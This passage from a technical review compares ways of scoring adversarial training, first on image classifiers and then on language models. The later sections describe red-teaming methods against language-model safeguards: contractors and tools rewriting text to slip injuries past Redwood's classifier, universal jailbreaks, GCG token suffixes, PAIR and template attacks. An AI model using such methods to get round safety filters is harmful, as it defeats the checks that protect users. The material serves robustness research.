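No experiment divides this gap exactly, but pairs of entries from the same paper give an idea of its sources:

- Extra images raised the accuracy of a 70-layer network by Gowal and colleagues from 57.14% to 65.87%.
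- With a million generated images in each case, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reached 56.66% with an 18-layer network and 64.20% with a 70-layer one.
- The leader's smaller sibling, an 82-layer network that also trained with 300 million generated images, has 71.59%, about two points less than the leader.

Extra data and larger networks could explain the whole gap without any change in the attack. Their gains may not be additive, though, because larger networks may make better use of extra images.

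In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the leaderboard's first place, with the ten-step TRADES attack from 2019. In one experiment, they kept the attack, network and number of epochs fixed and varied only the share of generated images in the training data. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD test rose by about 17 points, from 56.85% with no generated images to 73.77% with 90% generated images.

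Wu and colleagues also measured the effects of longer training and a larger network. Their smaller network reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. Tripling the epochs added 1.2 points, and a larger network added 0.9. The larger network, trained for 10,000 epochs, set the record.

Pan and Yao warn that very large sets of generated images can also blur the distinction between training and test data, making robustness look better than it is. We can therefore infer very little about a training attack from a model's place on the leaderboard.

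### A shared recipe can favour one attack

Using the same recipe for every attack also has a weakness, because the best settings for one attack may be poor for another. Pang and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for models trained with PGD, but by only 1.1 points for models trained with random-start FGSM. PGD's lead therefore grew from 5.7 points to 8.1. Both comparisons use the same weight decay for the two attacks, and neither is obviously the right one.

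The order of two methods can also differ between a paper and the benchmark. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes the penalty in N-AAER, reports 22.93% for N-AAER on CIFAR-100 and 22.68% for N-FGSM. The benchmark has N-FGSM ahead by 2.1 points. Neither gap is clear-cut over three runs. The paper also reports results for larger perturbations, and at the largest size N-FGSM fell to 0.00% while N-AAER kept 3.46%. The benchmark cannot show this advantage because it tests only one perturbation size, 8/255.

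Pan and Yao, who chose the shared recipe, are among the inventors of LIET and FGSM-UAP, and may know better which settings suit these methods than which suit the others. They set label smoothing to 0.4, whereas Pang and colleagues recommend 0.1 to 0.2 for PGD and found slightly lower robustness at 0.4 than at 0.3 on an 18-layer network. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen differently, though Pan and Yao's choice is no sign of bad faith.

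A fairer comparison would tune the recipe separately for each attack, with the same number of trials:

$$U_{\text{tuned}}(A;B)=\max_{r}R(A,r,B)-\max_{r}R(A_0,r,B)$$

The search for the best r should use validation images and a strong attack, since PGD-10 would have missed a failure like ELLE's. The researcher would then retrain each winner with new seeds, because the best of several noisy results is usually inflated by luck. This procedure measures what an attack can achieve with careful tuning, while a fixed recipe measures the effect of swapping one attack for another and changing nothing else.

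Tuning takes more computing time but is feasible. Based on the benchmark's timings, training all 21 methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 17 hours on one GPU. Trying five recipes for each would take about 87 hours, and the same search on Tiny-ImageNet would take nearly five times as long.

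## Benefits beyond the attack trained on: unseen perturbations and clean accuracy

Even a carefully tuned comparison shows how useful an attack is against one kind of test only. Most of the image experiments so far trained and tested on small ℓ∞ changes, but a real attacker might warp a picture, recolour it or change a few pixels a lot. To see how far the benefit of training spreads, researchers train a model on each of several attacks and test every model against every attack. The results form a table:

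$$R_{ij}=R(A_i,B_j)$$

Each row belongs to a training attack Aᵢ and each column to a test attack Bⱼ. The usual score compares two entries in a single column. A whole row shows what training on Aᵢ protects against and what it makes worse. The entries on the diagonal, where a model faces the attack it trained on, are the least trustworthy because of gradient masking. (Researchers also study such transfer between attacks on language models.)

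### Transfer between five kinds of perturbation

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, made such a table for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 100 classes of ImageNet. They used five kinds of attack:

- ℓ∞ attacks are the usual kind.
- ℓ² attacks limit the overall length of the change, so they can alter many values slightly or a few values a lot.
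- ℓ¹ attacks limit the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- JPEG attacks apply an ℓ∞ limit to the frequency values that the JPEG format stores, instead of to the colours.
- Elastic attacks shift pixels to nearby positions, which warps the image smoothly.

Each kind had six or seven perturbation sizes, making 32 attacks in all, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong class.

Elastic training transferred poorly. At sizes of 4 and above, it generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against all four other kinds. Training against ℓ² attacks transferred much better. Compared with ℓ∞ training of matched strength, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against everything else. Kang and colleagues call ℓ² training "weakly better" and see this as some evidence for using it instead of the usual ℓ∞ training.

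The choice of perturbation sizes for testing can distort such a comparison. If the elastic attacks in a table are stronger than the JPEG attacks, a model will look less robust to elastic attacks, whatever it has learned. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately choosing a biased range of sizes, which made the ℓ¹ and elastic attacks look stronger than they do in the full table.

### Unforeseen attack robustness

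The same five researchers proposed a score that corrects for differences in difficulty in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR) divides a model's accuracy against attack B by the accuracy of models trained on B itself, over six perturbation sizes:

$$\text{UAR}(B)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(B,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(B,\varepsilon_k)}$$

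The adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the accuracy that Kang and colleagues got against B at size ε_k by training on B at whichever size worked best. The table gives their ATA values for elastic attacks and the accuracies of an invented model.

| Size of the elastic attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on elastic attacks (ATA) | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 402.3 |
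| Invented model | 80% | 72% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 244 |

The invented model's UAR is 100 × 244/402.3, or about 61. Its plain average accuracy is 41%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a model can be when trained on the same attack it is tested against. That accuracy varies greatly between attacks. At the largest size, it is only 1.1% for the JPEG attack but 64.7% for an attack that adds artificial fog.

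Kang and colleagues summarise a model's robustness to attacks it has not trained on by averaging its UAR over six attacks: ℓ¹, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (which covers the image with a striped texture). They call this average mUAR and ask researchers not to train on any of the six. The table shows some of their results, with budgets on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ² | mUAR |
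|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ², budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ², budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both, budgets 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 16 improves the ℓ∞ score by 6.5 points but lowers mUAR, the average score against the six unseen attacks, by 4.7. Someone who tests only with ℓ∞ attacks would miss this drop and call the larger budget an improvement.

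The best ℓ² model has an mUAR 8.4 points higher than the best ℓ∞ model, possibly because ℓ² attacks produce more varied changes. With a budget of 2,400, an ℓ² attack can change every colour value in these images by about 6, or change a small area much more. The comparison slightly favours ℓ² training, because ℓ¹ attacks also produce concentrated changes and count for a sixth of mUAR.

Training on two attacks at once helped little. Kang and colleagues ran both attacks on each image and trained on the example with the higher loss. Adding ℓ∞ to ℓ² training doubled the computation but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Other combinations reduced robustness. A model trained on ℓ¹ attacks alone scored 87 against ℓ¹ and 59 against ℓ∞. Adding ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8 lowered these scores to 62 and 44, so the model became less robust even to the added attack.

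A model can gain some protection against unseen attacks without training on any attack. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet from 13.2 to 23.2. It also raised clean accuracy by almost one percentage point.

### The competitiveness ratio

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 published CIFAR-10 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Their competitiveness ratio (CR) also compares a model with specialists, but does so separately for every attack P, where each strength counts as a separate attack:

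$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad
\text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc\*(P) is the average accuracy of three 18-layer networks trained on P. The invented model above would have an average CR of 52 over the six elastic attacks, compared with a UAR of 61. UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, so it gives more weight to small perturbations, where accuracies are high, while the average CR weights every size equally. The model's worst-case CR is 9, from the largest attack, where its accuracy is 2% and the specialist's is 22.5%.

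The worst-case and average versions of CR ranked the published models very differently. The three best models by worst case were fourth, fifth and sixth by average. Two of them had trained on attacks limited by LPIPS, a distance meant to match how different two images look to people. The third had trained without adversarial examples, using a penalty on differences in the network's internal activity between randomly altered copies of an image.

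The highest average CR was 67.76, and the highest worst-case CR was 3.30. Since acc\* cannot exceed 100%, a worst-case CR of 3.30 means that at least one attack leaves the model with 3.3% accuracy or less, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The models with the highest worst-case CR are therefore not robust in any practical sense, and they also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16 models.

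The benchmark results also support ℓ² training. Two of the models tested come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and use the same architecture and generated images. The ℓ²-trained version was among the leaders on both average CR and clean accuracy, while the ℓ∞-trained version ranked seventh on average CR.

Changes to the training recipe that help against a single attack had mixed effects here. In Dai and colleagues' own training runs with LPIPS attacks, 18- and 34-layer networks generally had higher CRs than 50- and 101-layer ones. Training for longer raised the average CR but lowered the worst case, because robustness to elastic attacks fell. Training with a million generated images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same. Dai and colleagues call 69.14 the best average so far, but they evaluated these runs with weaker ℓ∞, ℓ² and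 ℓ¹ tests than the leaderboard uses, so comparing it with leaderboard scores is unreliable.

### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench's other measure, the stability constant, shows how sharply accuracy changes when a model faces an attack slightly different from those it trained on. Dai and colleagues define the difficulty s(P) of an attack as the error rate of an 18-layer network trained on it. The constant is

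$$L_\alpha=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\text{acc}(P_1)-\text{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}\quad\text{with } |s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha$$

P₁ is an attack the model trained on, at any strength up to its training budget, and P₂ is any attack in the benchmark. Their difficulty may differ by at most α = 3 percentage points. If a model has 50% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another that is 2 points harder, the ratio of the accuracy gap to the difficulty gap is 15. A low constant means accuracy changes little between similarly difficult attacks.

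This measure changes the ranking again. Five models were trained on ℓ¹, ℓ² and ℓ∞ attacks together. One of them, which also used extra data, was among the leaders on average CR and clean accuracy but third of the five on stability, with a constant of 1,901. The version without extra data was first, with 1,494.

These values are suspiciously large. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant of 1,494 requires two attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.07 points, or fewer than seven of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the three reference networks could easily change such a small difference, and therefore the constant. Requiring a minimum difference in difficulty between attacks would make the measure more reliable.

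*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) found that CIFAR-10 models trained at a single perturbation budget lose substantial accuracy when tested at a different one. The robustness gained from training on an attack can therefore transfer poorly even to other sizes of the same perturbation.

### Multi-attack results from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading RobustBench models with several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone. Their average robustness fell by 12.3 points, and their robustness to the worst norm was 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ figure. The ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ¹ attacks.

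Many recent papers report union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. As *S2O* (2026) notes, it can never exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. *Generalist++* (2025), however, uses "union robustness" to mean the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ² accuracy. A model with 50% accuracy under one attack and 60% under the other would score 55% by that definition, but its union accuracy would be between 10% and 50%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

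*Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to suitable parts of a larger model, reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 over ℓ¹, ℓ² and ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for the two earlier methods in its comparison. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, about two points more than the better of those two.

Training on every attack at once takes a lot of compute, and according to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), defences designed for unforeseen attacks do not achieve high robustness across attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore use one attack per training step and estimate which attack would be most useful next.

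They first measured transfer between attacks by retraining an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model for three epochs on each attack. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ² or ℓ¹ attacks helped against most of the others, such as blur and fog, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to the three norms. The changes in accuracy across the whole table summed to −35.5 percentage points. The retraining was sequential, so the order of the attacks may have influenced the results.

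Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, scores each attack v by its own recent progress plus its estimated effect on the others:

$$R_v=R_v^{\text{self}}+\sum_{k\ne v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{current}}}$$

L_k is the loss under attack k, measured at each of its two most recent uses, n_{v,k} is the number of times the program used v between those two uses, and w_k is the weight the user gives attack k to reflect its importance. Suppose the loss under blur falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and three of the ten steps in between used fog. Fog then gets 0.3 × log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.03, multiplied by blur's weight.

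Unlike a Shapley value, this score needs no extra training runs, but it is crude. It credits every attack used in the interval in proportion to its use, even if one caused the whole improvement and another worked against it. The score also depends on the loss under the training attacks, so gradient masking could look like progress.

### Training attacks that raise clean accuracy

All of these measures reward robustness, and researchers usually treat lower clean accuracy as the trade-off. *VanillaBench* measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench by comparing them with ordinary ones. But clean accuracy can also be the goal. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples as extra training data to make a classifier more accurate on normal images.

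AdvProp keeps separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images, as Xie and Yuille had done when studying robustness. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program attacks a batch of clean images, running the network with an auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
2. It runs the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the altered images through the auxiliary ones.
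3. It adds the two losses and updates the weights. Apart from normalisation, both kinds of image share all layers.

AdvProp's auxiliary layers are needed only during training. On ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp raised it to 77.1% with the same attack.

Xie and colleagues then varied the strength of the attack used to train EfficientNets, a family of classifiers ranging in size from B0, the smallest here, to B7. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet.

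| Training attack | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| Budget 1, one step | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| Budget 2, three steps | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| Budget 3, four steps | 77.3% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Budget 4, five steps | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

The weakest attack is the most useful on the smallest network and the strongest is slightly harmful, but this order reverses on the largest network. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. The differences are only a few tenths of a point, and there are no repeated runs, but the trend is consistent at both ends of the range.

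The kind of attack mattered even less. Xie and colleagues compared PGD with one version without a random start and another without a budget. On B7 the three reached 85.2%, 85.2% and 85.3%. Even without a budget, the attack was still limited, because five steps of size 1 can move a colour value by at most 5.

Normalisation may affect whether a stronger attack helps. When Xie and colleagues raised the budget to 6 and the number of steps to seven, B7's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 85.3% with AdvProp but fell from 85.1% to 85.0% with ordinary adversarial training. Each change is only 0.1 percentage points, so this is weak evidence.

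Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, give a clearer example of how the goal affects the choice of attack. They trained a ResNet-50 with AdvProp and tested it on clean images, on images with corruptions such as noise and blur (where lower corruption error is better), and on stylised images, which keep objects' shapes but not their textures.

| Training attack | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Stylised accuracy | Computation |
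|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 76.2% | 58.5 | 7.8% | 1× |
| One step | 105 | 77.5% | 54.3 | 8.6% | 3× |
| Five steps | 105 | 77.0% | 52.0 | 12.0% | 7× |
| One step | 35 | 73.9% | 59.6 | 9.3% | 1× |
| Five steps | 15 | 66.8% | 66.2 | 8.6% | 1× |

The one-step attack is the best choice for clean accuracy, and the five-step attack is better for corrupted or stylised images. Both attacks reduce clean accuracy when they are limited to the computation used in ordinary training. Mei and colleagues avoided this loss by attacking only a small share of the images and reusing gradients, which gave 76.5% clean accuracy with the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

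### Who chooses the weights?

A training attack therefore has no single value until someone states the goal. A simple way to do so is to give each test a weight:

$$V(A)=\sum_j w_j\,R(A,B_j)$$

Clean accuracy can be one of the tests. The weight given to each test can decide which attack is best. In Kang and colleagues' ℓ∞ results, for example, increasing the training budget from 8 to 16 raised the ℓ∞ score by 6.5 points and lowered mUAR by 4.7. Judged on these two scores alone, the larger budget is better only if the ℓ∞ score gets more than 42% of the weight.

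One can object that nobody can justify 42%, or any other figure. Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on which attacks are on the list. MultiRobustBench weights its nine kinds of attack equally, but two of them alter JPEG values and two move pixels, so these types of change count double. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy changes the weights, so a point gained against an attack whose specialist scores 20% counts four times as much as one gained where the specialist scores 80%. Using an average also means assuming that attackers choose attacks without regard to what works.

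Scoring models only on their worst case removes the need to weight the attacks, but a single attack can decide the result. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with extra training data, elastic attacks largely determined the worst-case score. The choice of attacks still matters, because adding one very strong attack could change every model's score.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a single ranking, but a weaker reason to distrust the table itself. If one training attack does better than another in every column, it ranks higher however the columns are weighted. The ℓ² attack with a budget of 1,200 nearly does this against the ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8. It gives higher clean accuracy, a higher ℓ² score and a higher mUAR, and does worse only on the ℓ∞ score, by about ten points.

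When no attack is best on every test, researchers can check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable ways of combining the results. Dai and colleagues divided the average accuracy by the specialists' average, instead of averaging the ratios, and the same three models ranked highest. With a similar change to the worst-case score, the top three stayed the same but their order reversed.

Some users can also justify their weights with what they know about their attackers. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. An ad blocker's maker can study these alterations and give them the most weight, but will have to revise the weights when the advertisers change their methods.

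## Time and compute needed to break the trained model

Accuracy doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Someone attacking a language model can usually type anything, so no small budget ε limits the search, and a patient attacker nearly always finds a failure. Researchers therefore also measure how many minutes a person needs to break a model, or how much computation a program needs. (The training times in image benchmarks measure the defender's time instead.) By this measure, an attack is useful for training if training on it makes the model take more time or computation to break.

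### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how many minutes it took to break their model. The team, at the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, wanted a model that would almost never make one particular kind of mistake. Their system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to a person or animal. Injuries include illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They stand in for the catastrophic actions that a future AI system must never take.

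One language model writes the sentences. A second, the classifier, has 304 million parameters and scores how likely each sentence is to describe an injury. The system keeps drawing sentences until one scores below a threshold.

A lower threshold blocks more descriptions of injuries but also more harmless sentences. Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which people still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones, which was about 0.2%. The classifiers then rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people preferred the filtered version in 49% to 50% of comparisons, where 50% means no loss of quality. Such a strict filter barely lowers quality because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. It would probably lower quality more on a task with few good answers.

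The baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Ziegler and colleagues then added data from three training attacks, one after another:

- **Manual attack.** Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training snippets.
- **Automatic paraphrasing.** The language model GPT-3 rewrote the manual examples, and a program kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This gave 12,514 snippets.
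- **Tool-assisted rewriting.** Contractors started from a snippet with an injury and edited it until its score fell below 5%. The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most and listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This gave 4,904 snippets.

People labelled all the results because no program could reliably tell whether a rewritten sentence still described an injury. They found an injury in 62% of the tool-assisted snippets, 46% of the manual ones and 21% of the paraphrases.

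### Too few failures to count

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline missed two of these, the classifier with manual examples missed three, and the two later classifiers missed two each.

These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the researchers would need about 46 misses from one classifier and 23 from the other to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a separate sample for each. Finding that many misses would take more than two million labelled snippets per classifier.

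Ambiguous labels add further doubt. The four classifiers missed only four distinct snippets in total, and Ziegler and colleagues judged just one of these to be a clear injury. The baseline missed that snippet and the final classifier caught it, but the final classifier missed one about a character who "didn't look so good" and may only have been drunk. Both classifiers therefore have two misses, although the baseline's were arguably worse.

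Counting misses also doesn't measure the failure rate of the whole system. Some story openings lead to injuries more often than others, so the system draws more sentences for them, and each draw gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to openings whose continuations the classifier rarely accepts. They estimated 3.0 injuries per 100,000 outputs with the baseline and 2.2 with the final classifier. The 95% intervals, 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, largely overlap.

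### Minutes per failure

Contractors who were trying to fool the classifiers found failures far more often. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore compare classifiers by the average time per failure:

$$T=\frac{\text{total time spent attacking}}{\text{number of confirmed failures}}$$

The total includes unsuccessful attempts. If a contractor finds failures after 10 and 20 minutes and then gives up on a third attempt after 30, T is 60/2 = 30 minutes. Averaging only the successful attempts would give 15.

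In the main test, each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one it was. A program recorded their working time over 14 days and clocked them out after five idle minutes. Two other contractors checked each example, and a third settled disagreements. A smaller experiment measured the time without the rewriting tool. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

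| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three training attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier with the tool and multiplied it by 2.2 without the tool, so the benefit wasn't limited to attacks made with the tool. But the tool cancels most of that benefit. Contractors with the tool broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, only six minutes more than contractors without it needed to break the untrained one.

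Training also seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the examples written against earlier classifiers. Examples written against the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

### What the minutes depend on

A pass-or-fail score would have missed this progress, because contractors broke every classifier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also measures how long its testers take to find universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk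 from the institute, reports that every system tested still failed eventually. These figures compare whole products with many safeguards, so we can't tell from them what any training attack contributed.

The time also depends on what the attacker is looking for. Davies reports five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Redwood's contractors had an incentive to look for mild injuries, since any injury counted and a mild one is easier to hide. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. The labellers had no "unsure" option, so many borderline cases counted as failures.

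The times may therefore not reflect the full benefit of training. One researcher rated ten examples against each classifier, without knowing which classifier each example was for, and found the injuries somewhat less severe for the more heavily trained classifiers. If that difference is real, contractors needed twice as long and the failures they found were milder. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample was small and only one person rated it.

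The attackers' skill also affects the results. One researcher used the tool for about an hour and produced an example in which a character dies instantly when his heart explodes. Ziegler and colleagues say that their own staff used different methods from the contractors and found more serious failures. A different team could have measured different times, and perhaps a different benefit from training.

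Ziegler later told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a much lower failure rate on ordinary stories, but adversarial training had not measurably changed it. Ziegler thought that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that the classifier was probably still weak against others. The broad definition of injury had also put many ambiguous cases in the test. Ziegler would have preferred to train on a broad definition and test on a narrower one, to leave a margin of safety.

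Contractors can also take longer to break the model because the classifier has learned to recognise their habits. If they all make the same unusual word substitutions, a classifier that flags those words will slow them down without being any better at recognising injuries in general. Testing with the attack used in training has this known problem, even when people carry out the attack.

### One attack or more data?

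Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so every classifier trained on 166,210 snippets. The doubling therefore can't be due to the later classifiers having more data.

The mix of labels did change, however. About 10% of the original snippets contained an injury, but a far larger share of the added ones did. By the paper's figures, the final training set had about a quarter more snippets with injuries than the baseline's. Some of the gain could therefore come from training on more injuries of any kind. A control classifier trained with the same number of extra injuries from ordinary stories would show how much.

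The study also doesn't show how useful each attack was on its own. The second classifier was trained with the manual examples, the third also with the paraphrases, and the fourth with both plus the tool-assisted examples. The time needed to find each failure rose at every stage, but each gain depends on the data added earlier. The attacks also supplied very different amounts of data, and the main test used the same tool as the last training attack, which favours that attack.

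Shapley values, with minutes per failure as the utility, would separate the contributions of the three attacks. They require testing eight classifiers, which would take about a month with the same staff, since testing four took 14 days. The values would also depend on whether each attack gets the same number of examples or the same amount of paid time. Checking a paraphrase takes much less time than writing an example, so paraphrasing could be worth less per example but more per hour.

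The confidence intervals also don't measure how much the times would change with retraining, because contractors attacked only one classifier per stage. Ziegler and colleagues chose it as the best of 25 trained with different seeds and learning rates.

### Counting computation instead of minutes

Effort is easier to measure reproducibly for attack programs than for people, who tire and learn new tricks from one day to the next. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, records the number of passes through the model, the elapsed time, and the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. The number of FLOPs doesn't depend on the hardware. The toolbox measures finding a prompt separately from sampling answers to it, because nearly all the effort goes into the first step in some attacks and the second in others.

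In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared attackers with defenders by how much computation each used. They turned language models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in one family, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the text. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens and keeps the best one.

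In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model and added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They increased the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training because a weak attack soon stopped finding failures.

Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation C. For a success rate p, a straight line describes the trend:

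$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\log_{10}C+b$$

While p is small, it grows roughly as Cᵃ. If a is 0.5, for instance, the attacker must quadruple the computation to double the success rate. A training attack can help the defender by lowering b, which multiplies the computation needed to reach any given success rate by a constant, or by lowering a, which makes extra computation less effective. We can't tell from a single success rate whether a or b has changed.

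Howe and colleagues describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, because they needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness but more computation in total. For example, if a model ten times the size needed half as many rounds, but each round took about ten times as much computation, the total would be about five times higher.

### Does the attacker or the defender gain more?

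Howe and colleagues then estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. The training cost includes both the search for adversarial examples and the weight updates. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope s shows how the two costs grow together:

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}$$

The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by only 41%.

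This compares growth rates, not total compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment has to use compute again for each text. Larger models also took more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from one defence and a few simple tasks.

Whatever their size, models trained on attack strings at the end of the text didn't reliably resist strings at the beginning. An attack can therefore need a lot of compute only because it puts the string where the model was trained to resist it.

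Howe and colleagues compared training models on GCG with training them on RandomToken, an attack that tries random strings until one works. Training on RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and larger models benefited less. Training on GCG lowered the rate to below 5% for models of every size, although these models were tested on the same attack they were trained on. Howe and colleagues add that attacks on a model's internal values find training examples with less computation than GCG does, which could improve the slope for the defender.

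### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots an attack's success rate against the average computation spent on each harmful request, and summarises each curve by the computation at which the attack succeeds on half of the requests. It compares models and stages of training rather than attacks used for training. The closest it comes to comparing such attacks is a comparison of Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language.

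They tested both with three attacks, for up to ten steps each. JailBroken puts the request into ready-made templates. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. GCG adds a string of tokens, as before. The table gives computation in trillions of FLOPs.

| Test attack | Compute to 50% success, original | Compute to 50% success, safety-trained | Success within ten steps, original | Success within ten steps, safety-trained |
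|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |

Safety training increased the computation needed to break the model by 43% with PAIR and 16% with JailBroken, but made the model easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the training prompts, which were in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that no person would write. Under PAIR, the safety-trained model is easier to break than the untrained one at low computation but harder at higher computation, so a test at a single budget could suggest that safety training either helped or hurt.

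To score a training attack this way, researchers would train copies of one model on different attacks with the same recipe, and then draw a curve for every copy under every test attack. An attacker is free to choose the cheapest method, so a natural summary for training attack A is

$$W(A)=\min_B C_{50}(A,B)$$

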